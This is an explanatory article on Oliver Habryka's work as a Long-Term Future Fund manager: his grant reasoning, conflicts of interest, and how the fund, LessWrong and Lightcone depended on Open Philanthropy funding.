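# Oliver Habryka's work with the Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy, 2017–2023

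## What was Habryka's role at the Long-Term Future Fund, and was he ever its chair?

Oliver Habryka leads Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the Lighthaven events venue and LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). From autumn 2018 he was also a part-time grantmaker on the committee of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). The fund used donations to make mostly small grants to people trying to reduce catastrophic risks, above all from AI. It grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good.

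Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was a far larger funder than the LTFF. It advises wealthy donors on their grants, and most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Between 2017 and 2023, Open Philanthropy helped fund the LTFF, LessWrong and Lightcone.

Habryka was a fund manager at the LTFF and never its chair, though people often describe him as chair. As a fund manager, he belonged to the committee that assessed and voted on applications, and he remained on it until the fund closed in 2026. Four other people chaired the fund in that time.

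### From CEA to LessWrong

Habryka studied computer science and mathematics at Berkeley, and while still a student he worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that later created the LTFF. He was strategic director of its American branch and ran the EA Global conferences of 2015 and 2016. LessWrong had already shaped his plans. Writers on the forum who compared careers for people who wanted to earn money and give it away repeatedly ranked software engineering first, especially in the United States. One of Habryka's main reasons for wanting to move there was that he thought he could make several times a German salary.

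By the time Habryka left CEA, the forum was in poor shape. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had largely stopped posting and moderating. The site ran on an old copy of Reddit's code with no tools for dealing with abuse, and one user was creating hundreds of fake accounts a day to vote down people he disliked. Moderators spent hours undoing the votes. Several attempts to revive the forum had already failed when Habryka told Matthew Graves, one New Year's Eve, that he was thinking of trying it himself. Graves turned out to be the site's "benevolent dictator for life", a title the community had given him because people trusted him. He had no plans for the site and told Habryka to go ahead.

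Habryka began rebuilding LessWrong in 2017. By his own account he was not much of a programmer, and some of the code he wrote that year was still slowing the site down long afterwards. But he thought the deeper problem was trust, because people don't want to write for a forum they expect to decline, and it declines when they stop writing. So he promised the core contributors that he would keep LessWrong healthy for five years. He came to believe that the visible work on the site mattered partly because it showed that somebody cared. By the end of the five years, he had handed the daily running of the site to Ruben Bloom and was spending more of his time bringing people together in person.

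### How the fund worked

The LTFF opened in 2017 as one of four funds on a donation platform, EA Funds. Caleb Parikh, who later ran EA Funds, wrote in *EA Funds organisational update* (2023) that CEA built the platform while at the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. The platform was meant to let donors give to a fund and leave the choice of recipients to someone with more time and knowledge.

At first, Nick Beckstead, who worked at Open Philanthropy, managed the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) alone. He had expected to use it for grants he liked but could not make through his employer, without spending much time on it. He found fewer such grants than he expected, partly because Open Philanthropy's budget for the same causes grew so quickly, and any extra time he had seemed better spent there. He also argued that the money would do more good if it were managed by people who had no other large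 source of funding. CEA worried that drawing managers only from Open Philanthropy and the charity evaluator GiveWell would narrow the range of views behind the grants. Beckstead made his last grants in July 2018 and stayed on as an adviser.

A committee of five replaced him that autumn. Its chair, Matt Fallshaw, was an entrepreneur who had helped to build and host the original LessWrong. In consultation with CEA, he picked Habryka, Helen Toner, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu as the other members. One reader immediately objected that none of them had a research record in the fields they would be funding, and that a medical funder would never judge a vaccine project this way. Fallshaw answered that he had chosen them for their intelligence, knowledge and connections, and that they would call in experts when their own knowledge wasn't enough. The objection has some force, since many of the grants went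 to research. The members were generalists, and donors were paying for their judgement of people and plans.

In the early years the committee worked in rounds. Its members voted independently and discussed the grants until they had a list, as they explained in *Long-Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019), and whoever was most excited about a grant wrote up the reasons, if they had time. The list was only a recommendation, and CEA then checked that each grant fitted its charitable purposes and that it could make the payment. EA Funds became a separate project in 2020, though it and CEA remained parts of the same legal entity. The managers were still volunteers at the end of that year, when they took questions from the public in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything* (2020).

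Fund managers later did more of the work alone. Zhang (2023), in *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair*, described an imagined working day in which one manager investigates an application, writes notes and a provisional score, and puts it to a vote. The other managers quickly read the application and notes and try to form their own views. By then, most applications got less review than this. Asya Bergal, chair at the time, said that usually one manager assessed an application and she took a second look.

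### The chairs

| Period | Who led the fund | Habryka's position |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to July 2018 | Nick Beckstead, sole manager | None |
| Autumn 2018 to July 2019 | Matt Fallshaw, chair | Fund manager |
| July 2019 to February 2021 | Matt Wage, chair | Fund manager |
| February 2021 to late 2023 | Asya Bergal, chair | Fund manager |
| After Bergal | Caleb Parikh, chair | Fund manager |

Fallshaw left for lack of time. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019) names "existing member Matt Wage" as the successor. Habryka, who was also an existing member, remained a member. Bergal later recalled that Wage was still chair when she joined as a fund manager in June 2020.

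The next handover is the best evidence on the question, because EA Funds ran it as a competition. Sixty-six outsiders applied for places across three funds, and sitting managers could reapply. Candidates assessed a sample grant and proposed new ones, and markers read most of this work without knowing whose it was. Candidates for chair also had to write a strategy for the fund. The selection panel made Bergal chair and reappointed Habryka as a manager, now for a fixed two-year term. The panel named only the people it appointed, so it is unclear whether he wanted the chair. In the same announcement, it gave a sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, an acting interim chair. EA Funds evidently announced temporary chairs when it had them, and no acting or interim title for Habryka has turned up.

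Habryka is not listed as chair for the end of 2023 either, which is when he would have filled in informally if he ever did. Bergal meant to step down that October, and Linchuan Zhang, another manager, advertised that month for a full-time successor. The next payout report, the public list of grants and the reasons for them, covers this period. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) lists Parikh as "fund chair" and Habryka as an author without a title. A year earlier, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which covered the previous sixteen months, also listed Habryka without a title, next to "Asya Bergal (chair)".

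The mistake is understandable, because people who followed the LTFF online mostly heard from Habryka. He wrote a large part of the 2019 explanations. He also posted the spring 2019 report on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and answered questions there, according to the fund's page for the round, *April 2019* (2019). In January 2020 he apologised on everyone's behalf for the brevity of the November write-ups (Habryka 2020, *Long-Term Future Fund*), and he later published the *Long-Term Future Fund* report on the November 2020 round. Fallshaw was chair at the time of the spring 2019 report, and Wage was chair for the other two posts.

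By the spring of 2021, Habryka was the only member of the 2018 committee still on the regular team. He had written in *Long-Term Future Fund April 2020 grants and recommendations* (2020) that he had decided to give the fund less time because he had become "less excited" about what it could add at the margin. He was still at the fund in December 2024, when he signed a call for applications with Zhang and Parikh, *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round* (2024).

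### What the chair did as the fund grew

The title of chair would have meant less in 2020 than in 2023, because the job grew. Bergal (2023), in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, remembered the chair of 2020 as "just a slightly special fund manager" who handed out the applications. A manager who wrote long public explanations could easily look more important than an early chair. By 2023 she was tracking deadlines, checking other people's assessments and, in her words, "half-heartedly managing a small team".

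Bergal also replaced the fund's three application rounds a year with rolling applications, an idea she credited to Ozzie Gooen. She stopped requiring detailed payout reports and let grantees ask for their grants to stay private. She thought making more good grants mattered more than explaining them to the public, though she acknowledged that others might reasonably disagree. These were among the largest changes in the fund's history, and anyone who mistakes Habryka for the chair will wrongly credit or blame him for them.

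The growth behind all this was steep:

| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 211 | 878 |
| Grants | 34 | 263 |
| Total | about $1.3M | about $9.1M |

The average grant changed little, from about $38,000 in 2020 to about $35,000 in the later period, so the LTFF spent seven times as much money by making nearly eight times as many grants. Someone had to read, judge and vote on each one, so the fund needed more staff time than if it had grown by making larger grants. Its managers had other jobs and gave the fund between three and ten hours a week, often nearer three. One answer in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a question session that Zhang (2023) opened, put the total effort at around one and a half full-time posts for some 250 grants a year.

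Bergal acknowledged that, as a result, half of all applicants waited more than 29 days for an answer, and a few waited far longer. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in late 2022 also brought down another large funder of the same causes, which sent more applicants to the LTFF and raised the stakes of each decision. The fund's culture suffered too, changing from a "lively epistemic forum" into a "solitary grantmaking machine". A former manager replied to her that the shortage of hours had also narrowed the choice of grantees, because busy people rely on friends' impressions, and applicants the managers already knew were much more likely to get money.

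Bergal doubted that lowering the standard for new managers would help, since she had to redo the work of weaker ones. She thought a full-time chair was more promising, and Zhang advertised that post in October 2023 at a salary of $120,000 to $240,000. The chair would set strategy, raise money, manage the other fund managers and make final decisions. The fund had never had a full-time chair. Parikh, who was already running all of EA Funds, became chair instead.

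### The closure in 2026

On 11 August 2026 Parikh announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that he and the other managers were stepping back and the fund would close. When the LTFF started, hardly anyone else made grants for AI safety. By 2026 several funders ran large programmes in the field, and billions of dollars from employees of AI companies seemed to be on the way. Parikh thought the field needed people who would notice neglected ideas and act on them, rather than more hours of evaluation. He believed people developed that judgement by building organisations or doing research, with grantmaking on the side.

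Parikh said the managers also had other commitments, and gave the example of Habryka, who had just started a funding platform called Lightcone Commons. Some of the grants Parikh liked best went to individuals, to companies or to work close to politics, and these brought legal or reputational risk for CEA, which by then housed EA Funds again. He had noticed that he was shaping his choices around what CEA could handle. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable but did not want to work under it. He stressed that these were his own views and that the other managers might not share all of them.

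Parikh decided that EA Funds would not give the LTFF's name to a new team, because he thought the fund's record reflected particular people's judgement and newcomers should earn their own. The successor got a different name and a leader from outside the old committee, Lowe Lundin, who introduced it the same day in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026).

An initial $0.9 million or so of the remaining money went to Lundin's fund. The old managers kept control of the other $2.8 million or so, for existing applicants and for projects in the first round of Lightcone Commons. Habryka was helping to direct the last of the LTFF's money while some of it passed through his own platform. Lightcone waived its fees of 3 and 2 per cent to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A reader on the forum approved of the waiver but pointed out that fees were a smaller problem than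 personal ties, because in so small a field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people giving the money.

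## How did Habryka choose grants and explain them in public?

Habryka backed people whose way of working impressed him and relied on researchers he trusted when he could not judge the work himself. He published his reasons at length, including his doubts. The spring 2019 round is the best example because he wrote most of the report and defended it in a thread of more than 180 comments.

The committee recommended 23 grants that spring, worth $923,150, from nearly 100 applications. Habryka wrote up 15 of them, worth $649,000, or 70 per cent of the money. Matt Wage wrote up four, Alex Zhu three and Helen Toner one. The member keenest on a grant usually wrote it up, so Habryka's share is a measure of how much of the round he argued for rather than of his control over the money.

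Habryka explained in the thread that each member and two advisers scored the applications from −5 to +5 in a shared spreadsheet, abstaining if they had a conflict of interest. They then discussed every application that at least one of them liked, and almost every grant they made had at least two fairly strong supporters. Habryka thought this favoured projects that everyone found vaguely good and nobody found exciting. Halfway through, the committee tried letting each member allocate 15 per cent of the budget largely at their own discretion, unless a colleague objected. Further suggestions competed for the rest. The new method added one grant and removed another, so the members evidently agreed about most of the list.

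### The novel, the student and the institute

Habryka thought funders in EA rarely told people why they had said yes or no. He wrote that there were "more publicly defensible" arguments for some of his grants, but he gave the reasons that had actually persuaded him and apologised that some would be hard to follow.

The most criticised grant was $28,000 to Mikhail Yagudin for copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan-fiction novel of about 2,000 pages by LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. The organisers of two mathematics olympiads would give it as a prize to about 650 contestants. Each set of four hardbacks would cost roughly $43.

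Habryka broke the case into three questions. He first asked how the book affects its readers. Many of the people he rated most highly in the community had come to it through the novel, including some members of the grant committee, and he thought its characters taught scientific thinking by example, making predictions and dropping hypotheses when the predictions failed. He then asked whether olympiad contestants were the right readers, and thought they were because they were very able and too young to have settled on a career. Finally, he asked whether the team could do the job. He considered this the weakest part of the case, since he didn't know Yagudin and had no strong endorsement of him. He was reassured by the team's contacts with people who had run similar projects, and by how little could go wrong.

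The first step seems to me at least as weak as the last. Habryka could see the readers who had gone on to work on AI risk, but he said the book had hundreds of thousands of readers, and he did not estimate how many of them it had changed.

One commenter objected to the grant on other grounds, arguing that if the aim was to recruit people to EA, there were cheaper books about EA, and a link to a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer would cost nothing. If the aim was to teach reasoning, the commenter added, olympiad contestants hardly needed the help. Habryka replied that recruiting school pupils into a movement would be wrong, and that the organisers wanted to give this book because they had read and liked it. He also thought that even very good mathematicians could learn to think better about the world, and that a small improvement in the best of them was worth a lot. This was a reasonable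 answer, but his own write-up had begun with the people the book had brought in, so the critic had some reason to read it as a recruitment plan.

Habryka funded Alex Turner's research with a $30,000 grant despite doubting its approach. Turner was a doctoral student working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He was trying to define mathematically how much an AI system changes its surroundings, so that designers could limit the side effects of its tasks. Habryka thought this line of work was very unlikely to make much progress on the central problems, and several researchers he had talked to agreed.

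Habryka liked how Turner had entered alignment research. Turner had worked through many mathematics textbooks and reviewed them on LessWrong, started on his own ideas long before he finished the reading, and asked for criticism early. Habryka wanted more people to enter the field this way. But he said he would not have recommended the grant, or at least not as much money, unless other researchers he trusted had been excited about the work. Without their support, he would have worried that the work might draw attention away from better approaches. He didn't think he spent enough time on alignment research to put much weight on his own view.

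Habryka called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older alignment organisation, "one of the most competent and skilled teams" in the field, but he recommended only $50,000 for it because it already had solid funding.

Funders in EA usually ask whether an organisation has room for more funding, meaning whether the next dollar would still do much good. Habryka suspected that they stopped funding the best organisations too early. He expected a few projects to do far more good than the rest, and he thought the reasons for this, such as the staff and the choice of problem, mostly stayed the same as a project grew. Suppose an organisation's early funding did ten times as much good per dollar as funding for a typical one. Even if extra money were only a third as useful to it, that money would still do more than three times as much good as money given to the typical organisation.

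The argument depends on knowing which organisations are in the tail, and Habryka admitted he had trouble telling. He also saw value in spreading money to learn what works, and thought too much money could make an organisation hire badly or lose focus. He ended up "confused" about what more money for MIRI would achieve. A year later the fund gave MIRI $100,000, and this time Toner made the case for the grant.

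The largest grant of the round, $150,000, went to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on clear thinking. Habryka had far more doubts about CFAR than about MIRI. He thought the workshops had done a great deal of good, but CFAR's founders and many other early staff had left, and those who remained seemed less interested in the introductory workshops he valued most. CFAR had also cancelled its autumn fundraiser after mishandling a community dispute, and without a grant it might have had to lay people off. It got three times as much as MIRI mainly because it needed the money more.

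A commenter asked why Habryka hadn't attached conditions to the grant. He answered that conditions encourage an organisation to do the minimum and hide its problems. He preferred to give the money without them and say what would change his mind about the next grant.

### Housemates, employers and strangers

In a note added to the post, Habryka disclosed that CFAR provided operational support to LessWrong, which made him "technically an employee" of CFAR. He worked a floor away from its offices. He said he was slightly more reluctant to be harsh about individuals there but felt free to criticise the organisation, and his long list of criticisms supports that.

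A $20,000 grant to a researcher who lived in the same group house as Habryka is harder to defend. Habryka was its main backer, though he acknowledged seeing no outside evidence that clearly showed the man's competence. He relied on his own impression and a strong recommendation from a collaborator who wanted to hire the researcher. The committee's rule on abstaining evidently did not stop a member from arguing for a housemate, and Habryka did not say whether he abstained from scoring this grant.

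Zhu, another member, was in the same position. One of his spring grants went to a man he had founded a company with. That August, he disclosed personal ties to three of the four people or projects he wrote up. One of the three was living with him at the time, and for that grant he included a separate assessment by Habryka. Disclosure lets readers discount a recommendation, but a second opinion is better, and the spring grant to a housemate came without one.

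Several commenters were more worried about applicants nobody on the committee knew. Habryka had said he turned down some good plans because he had no time to find out whether the applicants could carry them out. Checking a stranger properly took another five to ten hours of interviews and references, and he expected that without such checks the average grant would do more harm than good. One commenter replied that people without time to vet strangers should not be managing the fund.

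Habryka pointed out that he had never dealt directly with about six of his grantees. He gave weight to references from people he trusted and to good judgement shown in public, such as on LessWrong, and said that the committee's members had been picked partly because they knew different people. These points are a decent answer to the charge of favouring friends but a weaker one to the charge of favouring insiders, because people who write on LessWrong or know somebody a fund manager trusts are insiders too.

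### Praise, attacks and two lost grants

Many readers loved the report. One found it more informative than a typical report from the charity evaluator GiveWell, and another disagreed with some of the grants but thought much better of the fund for explaining them. A third reader guessed that individual donors and large funders such as Open Philanthropy would probably have missed 20 of the grants, worth $673,150 in total. Finding such grants was the fund's main purpose.

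Others questioned individual grants, asking why a charity was funding forecasting projects that might have taken investment, and why CFAR should get so much unrestricted money. One described the novel as "hardback copies of fanfiction".

Some readers worried more about the tone of the criticism than about the grants. Habryka was an unpaid volunteer, and his long explanations had given critics far more to attack than his colleagues' short paragraphs had. These readers argued that criticism like this would lead future managers to write less or refuse the job. Another commenter, who hoped to apply for a grant, thought that people who direct a movement's money need all the criticism they can get. Habryka sided mostly with the critics. He wanted people to be free to report a gut reaction before they had turned it into an argument, and he later said that he was happy with how the discussion had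 gone.

Habryka also offered public feedback to rejected applicants who asked for it, and he was willing to show where he had been wrong. The EA Hotel gave people free lodging in Blackpool while they worked on EA projects. Habryka had sent its founder feedback, including a complaint that the founder had been too eager for press coverage. The founder replied by email that reporters had turned up uninvited and that he had since refused about 20 requests. Habryka then posted his feedback in the thread with the founder's permission. He left the complaint in but noted that he now thought it mostly false.

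None of the criticism in the thread seems to have changed the list, but the Centre for Effective Altruism's checks did. The Long-Term Future Fund's final version has 21 grants worth $875,150. Both of the missing grants were Habryka's:

- **Mikhail Yagudin, $28,000 for the novels.** A private donor paid for them before CEA had decided.
- **Lauren Lee, $20,000 for work on burnout and productivity in the community.** The request did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. The committee recommended a revised version in the next round, and CEA turned it down as outside the fund's historical scope. A private donor funded this one too.

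### The later rounds

The August 2019 round was smaller, with 13 grants worth $415,697, and Habryka wrote up eight of them. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) report, he estimated very roughly that the round was 25 per cent less cost-effective than the spring one. He explained that he was often critical of projects he funded because he could only choose from the people who applied, and he could usually imagine a better project than the one proposed. Often he backed the only applicant working on something he thought important. This was part of his case for giving $20,000 to a writer who wanted to try writing a novel about existential risk.

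Habryka said that he might not have made three of the August grants under his name if the choice had been his alone, and that he wrote them up because he had more time than the members who wanted them. In both the spring and August rounds, Ben Pace, a colleague at LessWrong, wrote first drafts of some of the explanations, which he and Habryka then revised until they matched Habryka's thinking.

In the spring, Habryka had backed a $25,000 grant to AI Safety Camp, a research retreat for newcomers, and said he wanted to talk much more with the organisers before renewing it. They applied again in the August round, but he ran out of time to have that conversation, and the fund gave them $41,000. After approving the grant, he discovered that some of the feedback he had relied on was about a different event. He published all this and said he would not fund another camp without looking into it much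 more closely.

The following spring, he wrote short explanations of four grants for the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) report. He said they were short because of the pandemic and his decision to spend less time on the fund. He hoped to explain later why his enthusiasm for the fund had faded, and he put the chance of longer write-ups for that round or the next at 40 per cent.

One of the four grants showed how Habryka's older, longer explanations could be useful later. In 2019 the forecasting site Metaculus asked for $150,000, and he recommended $70,000 because nobody was running it full time. A year later it had a full-time leader, and Habryka had used the site more and liked it. He quoted his old doubts, explained why they no longer applied and recommended another $65,000.

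### How the grants turned out

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere (2021) tried to find out what the fund's grants had achieved. He covered the November 2018 round, which was the new committee's first, and the spring 2019 round. He searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each grantee and judged whether the project had done what the fund hoped, or something equally valuable. He mostly did not contact the grantees. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because he had possible conflicts of interest.

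| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40 per cent. He was partly disappointed, though he thought it might be about right for a fund that takes risks in the hope of a few big successes. The figure depends heavily on six grants he could find little about. If all six count as failures, 11 of 23 grants (48 per cent) met or beat expectations; if they are excluded, 11 of 17 (65 per cent) did. Sempere followed up some of the obscure grantees and found that they had done work that was unpublished or hard to find, so the lower figure is probably too low.

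These numbers don't show whether Habryka was a good judge, because they cover the whole committee and Sempere kept most of the individual verdicts private to spare the grantees. Sempere published two, both on grants that Habryka had written up. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, did better than expected. His average audience grew from about 20,000 views to 107,000, though nobody knows how many of those viewers became researchers. A community centre in Moscow did as well as expected.

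Sempere's most useful finding for a grantmaker was that applicants who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better. This fits Habryka's reasons for backing Turner, but is less favorable to grants that rested mainly on references and a good impression.

Asya Bergal later prioritised making more grants over writing detailed reports, which would have been hard to keep up anyway. Habryka had needed a colleague's help to explain 15 grants in a round, and by 2023 the fund was making more than 260 a year. Under Bergal, the fund reported its grants mainly through a public database. According to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, 11 per cent of the money it recommended between January 2022 and April 2023 went to grants that it did not report publicly. Bergal had hoped that individual managers would keep publishing their reasons without prompting,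 but in hindsight she thought it obvious that they wouldn't unless she actively encouraged them.

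## How much did the fund, LessWrong and Lightcone depend on Open Philanthropy?

LessWrong depended on Open Philanthropy the most. From late 2023, Open Philanthropy's grants equaled nearly all of the forum's planned budget and about half the annual spending of its parent, Lightcone. The LTFF had raised most of its money elsewhere, but Open Philanthropy employed the fund's chair and paid all of EA Funds' running costs.

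### The grants to LessWrong and Lightcone

Four awards in the name of LessWrong or Lightcone are on record:

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably April 2020 | LessWrong | $300,000 | General support |
| After April 2020 | LessWrong | $460,000 | General support |
| September 2022 | Lightcone | $4,500,000 over two years | General support, when Lightcone ran the forum and shared offices |
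| October 2023 | Lightcone | $2,960,000 over two years | $2,590,000 for LessWrong and new projects; $370,000 as an exit grant |
| **Total** | | **$8,220,000** | |

The first grant, which Open Philanthropy published without a date, is probably the "April 2020 support" it mentioned when it announced the $460,000 grant. Both grants also covered the team's work on other websites for rationalists and effective altruists. About nine-tenths of the total came in the last two grants, after the team had taken the name Lightcone and expanded beyond the forum. Open Philanthropy gave the 2022 money as general support, so Lightcone had some freedom in how to use it.

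These figures are a minimum, because grants to CFAR before 2024 could have paid for work on LessWrong without appearing under its name. CFAR was Lightcone's fiscal sponsor until 2024, meaning that it held Lightcone's money and Lightcone operated as part of its legal entity. Habryka was setting up a separate charity when he asked for donations that year on the funding site Manifund.

Open Philanthropy had some evidence that LessWrong was good value. In 2020 it asked people whose work it valued what had helped them enter their field or made them more effective. It weighted the answers by how much good it expected each person to do, and compared the results with what each organisation cost. Habryka published some of the figures in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024). LessWrong cost $46 per point of impact, against $88 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and $273 for CFAR.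 Only SPARC, a programme run mostly by volunteers, did better, at $9, excluding the value of the volunteers' time. Habryka was raising money at the time, and he noted that the survey was only one of many things Open Philanthropy considered.

### What the exit grant ended

Open Philanthropy made a two-part award to Lightcone in October 2023, a date given in Good Ventures' *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2023). It gave $2.59 million for LessWrong and "exploratory work on new projects", and $370,000 as an exit grant for everything else Lightcone did. An exit grant is a last payment that gives the recipient time to adjust.

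Open Philanthropy was still willing to back the forum and to let Habryka's team look for its next project, but it had stopped backing Lightcone's other existing work. Open Philanthropy did not publish a list of that work or its reasons for dropping it, but Lightcone had closed its shared offices by then, and its two other large projects were the Lighthaven venue and software for distributing other people's donations.

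Habryka later said that the cut was a large part of why he stopped working on Lightspeed Grants, a funding round that Lightcone ran itself. Its evaluators recommended $9.62 million of grants, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund included in the total for its second round of 2023. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided most of the money for both. Habryka had asked Open Philanthropy to pay for Lightspeed's software and staff, and it declined. He thought Open Philanthropy could reasonably see Tallinn as the better person to ask. But he had built Lightspeed to bring in other donors, so that the whole field would rely less on one or two rich people.

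The 2023 award of $2.59 million over two years averaged about $1.3 million a year. That was close to the $1.4 million a year that Habryka budgeted for LessWrong and related online work in his Manifund application, nearly all of it for staff. Some of the grant was for new projects, so it covered slightly less of the forum's costs than these figures suggest, but LessWrong would have struggled to replace it.

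### Lightcone's other backers

Lightcone had two other large funders, the FTX Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The Future Fund was FTX's charitable fund and closed when the exchange collapsed. FTX's estate sued Lightcone to get the money back. Lightcone settled for $1.7 million, which Habryka described as around half of what the Future Fund had given, implying grants of roughly $3.4 million. Legal fees took another 15 per cent, and the case took up most of Habryka's energy for a year.

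Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation paid for the settlement as an advance on later donations. Lightcone gets only half of what SFF's evaluators recommend for it until Tallinn has held back $1.29 million. SFF was already a limited source of money because its evaluators change from round to round, and about half of them have had to abstain on Lightcone because they were friends with people there.

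Habryka spent 10 to 20 per cent of his time on the LTFF for about five years. Lightcone never applied to it or to the EA Infrastructure Fund because the conflict of interest would have been too awkward, though he was confident that both would otherwise have viewed an application favourably. Not applying protected the LTFF from accusations of self-dealing, but it left Lightcone more dependent on the few large funders it could ask.

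Individual donors helped fill the gap in 2023. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Jed McCaleb, another cryptocurrency entrepreneur, each gave $1 million. The blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000.

Lightcone financed its venue, Lighthaven, separately. It bought a hotel in Berkeley for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million renovating it. Tallinn lent about $20 million, which covered the purchase and $3.5 million of the renovation. Habryka said most of the remaining cost was covered by SFF and Open Philanthropy, but did not say how much came from each. Tallinn was by far the venue's most important backer, but his money was a loan, on which he expected about $1 million a year in interest.

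The Future Fund never funded Lighthaven directly, but it encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively, and Habryka doubted that anyone would have taken the risk of funding the venue without FTX around. In 2024 Lighthaven earned $1.8 million and cost $2.6 million, including interest. Habryka had expected much lower revenue and upkeep, but the $800,000 shortfall was within the range he had predicted.

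### Open Philanthropy's share

The share of Lightcone's spending that Open Philanthropy covered can only be estimated, because the dates of its grants don't line up neatly with the budgets Habryka has published. Spreading each award evenly over its term gives these rough figures:

| Period | Open Philanthropy, per year | Lightcone's spending, per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 to September 2022 | about $0.3M | about $2.3M | about 14% |
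| From September 2022 | $2.25M | about $8M | about 28% |
| From October 2023 | $1.48M | about $3M | about 49% |

The first row is the least reliable. It assumes that the two LessWrong grants lasted the whole period, and the $2.3 million is an average that extends into early 2023. Lightcone probably spent less than that in 2020, before it had offices to pay for, so Open Philanthropy's share would have been higher at the start.

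The figure in the second row depends on whether the cost of building Lighthaven is counted. Lightcone was spending $8 million a year before it shrank in 2023, and that must have included much of the work on the hotel, since the $2.3 million average excludes construction. At that average, the 2022 award alone would have covered almost everything Lightcone did apart from building the venue. Habryka roughly estimates that Open Philanthropy, the Future Fund and SFF each supplied about a third of the money in 2022, which is close to the figure in the table.

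From October 2023 the true share may have been higher than half. The 2022 award nominally had another year to run, and Lightcone seems to have spent the new money faster than an even spread implies. By the end of 2024 it had only about $200,000 in the bank, although the last award was meant to run until October 2025.

Open Philanthropy's share rose even though its grants fell, because the Future Fund no longer existed and Lightcone had cut its spending by more than half.

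### The LTFF's ties to Open Philanthropy

The LTFF had more sources of money. In 2021 it received $675,000 from Tallinn through SFF, according to *July 2021*, a report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues on a period in which the fund made $982,469 of grants. It received two more large grants at the end of that year. By then it was growing too fast for small donors to keep up, and its *December 2021* report predicted that it would have to rely mainly on larger ones.

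Open Philanthropy made a sizable grant to EA Funds in February 2022. In the year to August 2023, it paid EA Funds' entire operations budget and what Parikh called "a substantial proportion" of the grant budgets of the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund. Parikh gave no percentage in *EA Funds organisational update*, but he noted that most of the LTFF's funding had come from elsewhere.

The funds were tied to Open Philanthropy through people as well as money. Bergal joined Open Philanthropy in April 2021, two months after she became chair of the LTFF, and held both positions for more than two years. Max Daniel, who chaired the EA Infrastructure Fund, joined the same Open Philanthropy team in November 2022. Both worked for the funds as volunteers. Claire Zabel supervised both at Open Philanthropy. She also sat on the board of the British charity that housed EA Funds, and in that role she met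 Parikh regularly to hear how the funds were doing and give advice.

Habryka did not work for Open Philanthropy or Zabel, but Zabel had investigated the $300,000 grant to LessWrong. An organisation he led took money from Open Philanthropy while he served on a committee whose chair reported to Zabel. No rule at either organisation seems to have forbidden this, and it was hard to avoid in a field with so few funders.

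Parikh thought the ties affected the managers' judgement. He had talked to several who believed they should give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than either he or Open Philanthropy's grantmaker for EA Funds thought necessary. Open Philanthropy placed few restrictions on its grants to EA Funds and, as an organisation, saw little of EA Funds' daily work.

### The separation of August 2023

The collapse of the Future Fund made both sides more eager for a funder that was visibly independent of Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's staff proposed the first steps early in 2023, and Parikh announced the changes that August. Daniel would step down as chair of his fund immediately, and Bergal would follow in October. Parikh would report to another board member instead of Zabel. Instead of making a fixed grant, Open Philanthropy would give $2 for every $1 other donors gave to either fund over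 six months, up to $3.5 million per fund.

Parikh wanted funders to hold a wider range of views and fewer projects to depend on a single funder. He hoped people would become more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy in public. He also wanted EA Funds to be free to try things that Open Philanthropy found less promising, and each organisation to be less exposed to the other's mistakes. But he also expected to spend much more time raising money, to turn down good applications and to have trouble finding new chairs.

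Zabel's reasons were similar, but she was more guarded about the funds. She wanted the match to increase the influence of outside donors who had looked at the funds and liked them. She wrote that the match was not "a strong endorsement", although Open Philanthropy had often valued projects that the funds supported and that it would not have found itself. The matching money would probably have gone to other longtermist grants otherwise. She also excluded the very largest donors from the match, because replacing one dominant funder with another would have defeated the purpose.

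Independence would be hard. Parikh believed the LTFF could spend $1 million a month on good projects, but he expected only about $120,000 a month from donors. The match would add $240,000 a month, leaving a monthly gap of $640,000. He calculated that another $1.27 million in donations over the six months would close the gap, but he seems to have overlooked the cap on the match. The matching money would have run out before the fund reached its target, so donors would have had to give nearly $1.8 million more rather than $1.27 million.

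Open Philanthropy would provide two-thirds of the money raised through the match, so for six months the LTFF could have drawn a larger share of its new funding from Open Philanthropy than before. But outside donors would now decide how much Open Philanthropy gave, and if the LTFF failed to persuade them, it would get little from either.

### How Lightcone's dependence ended

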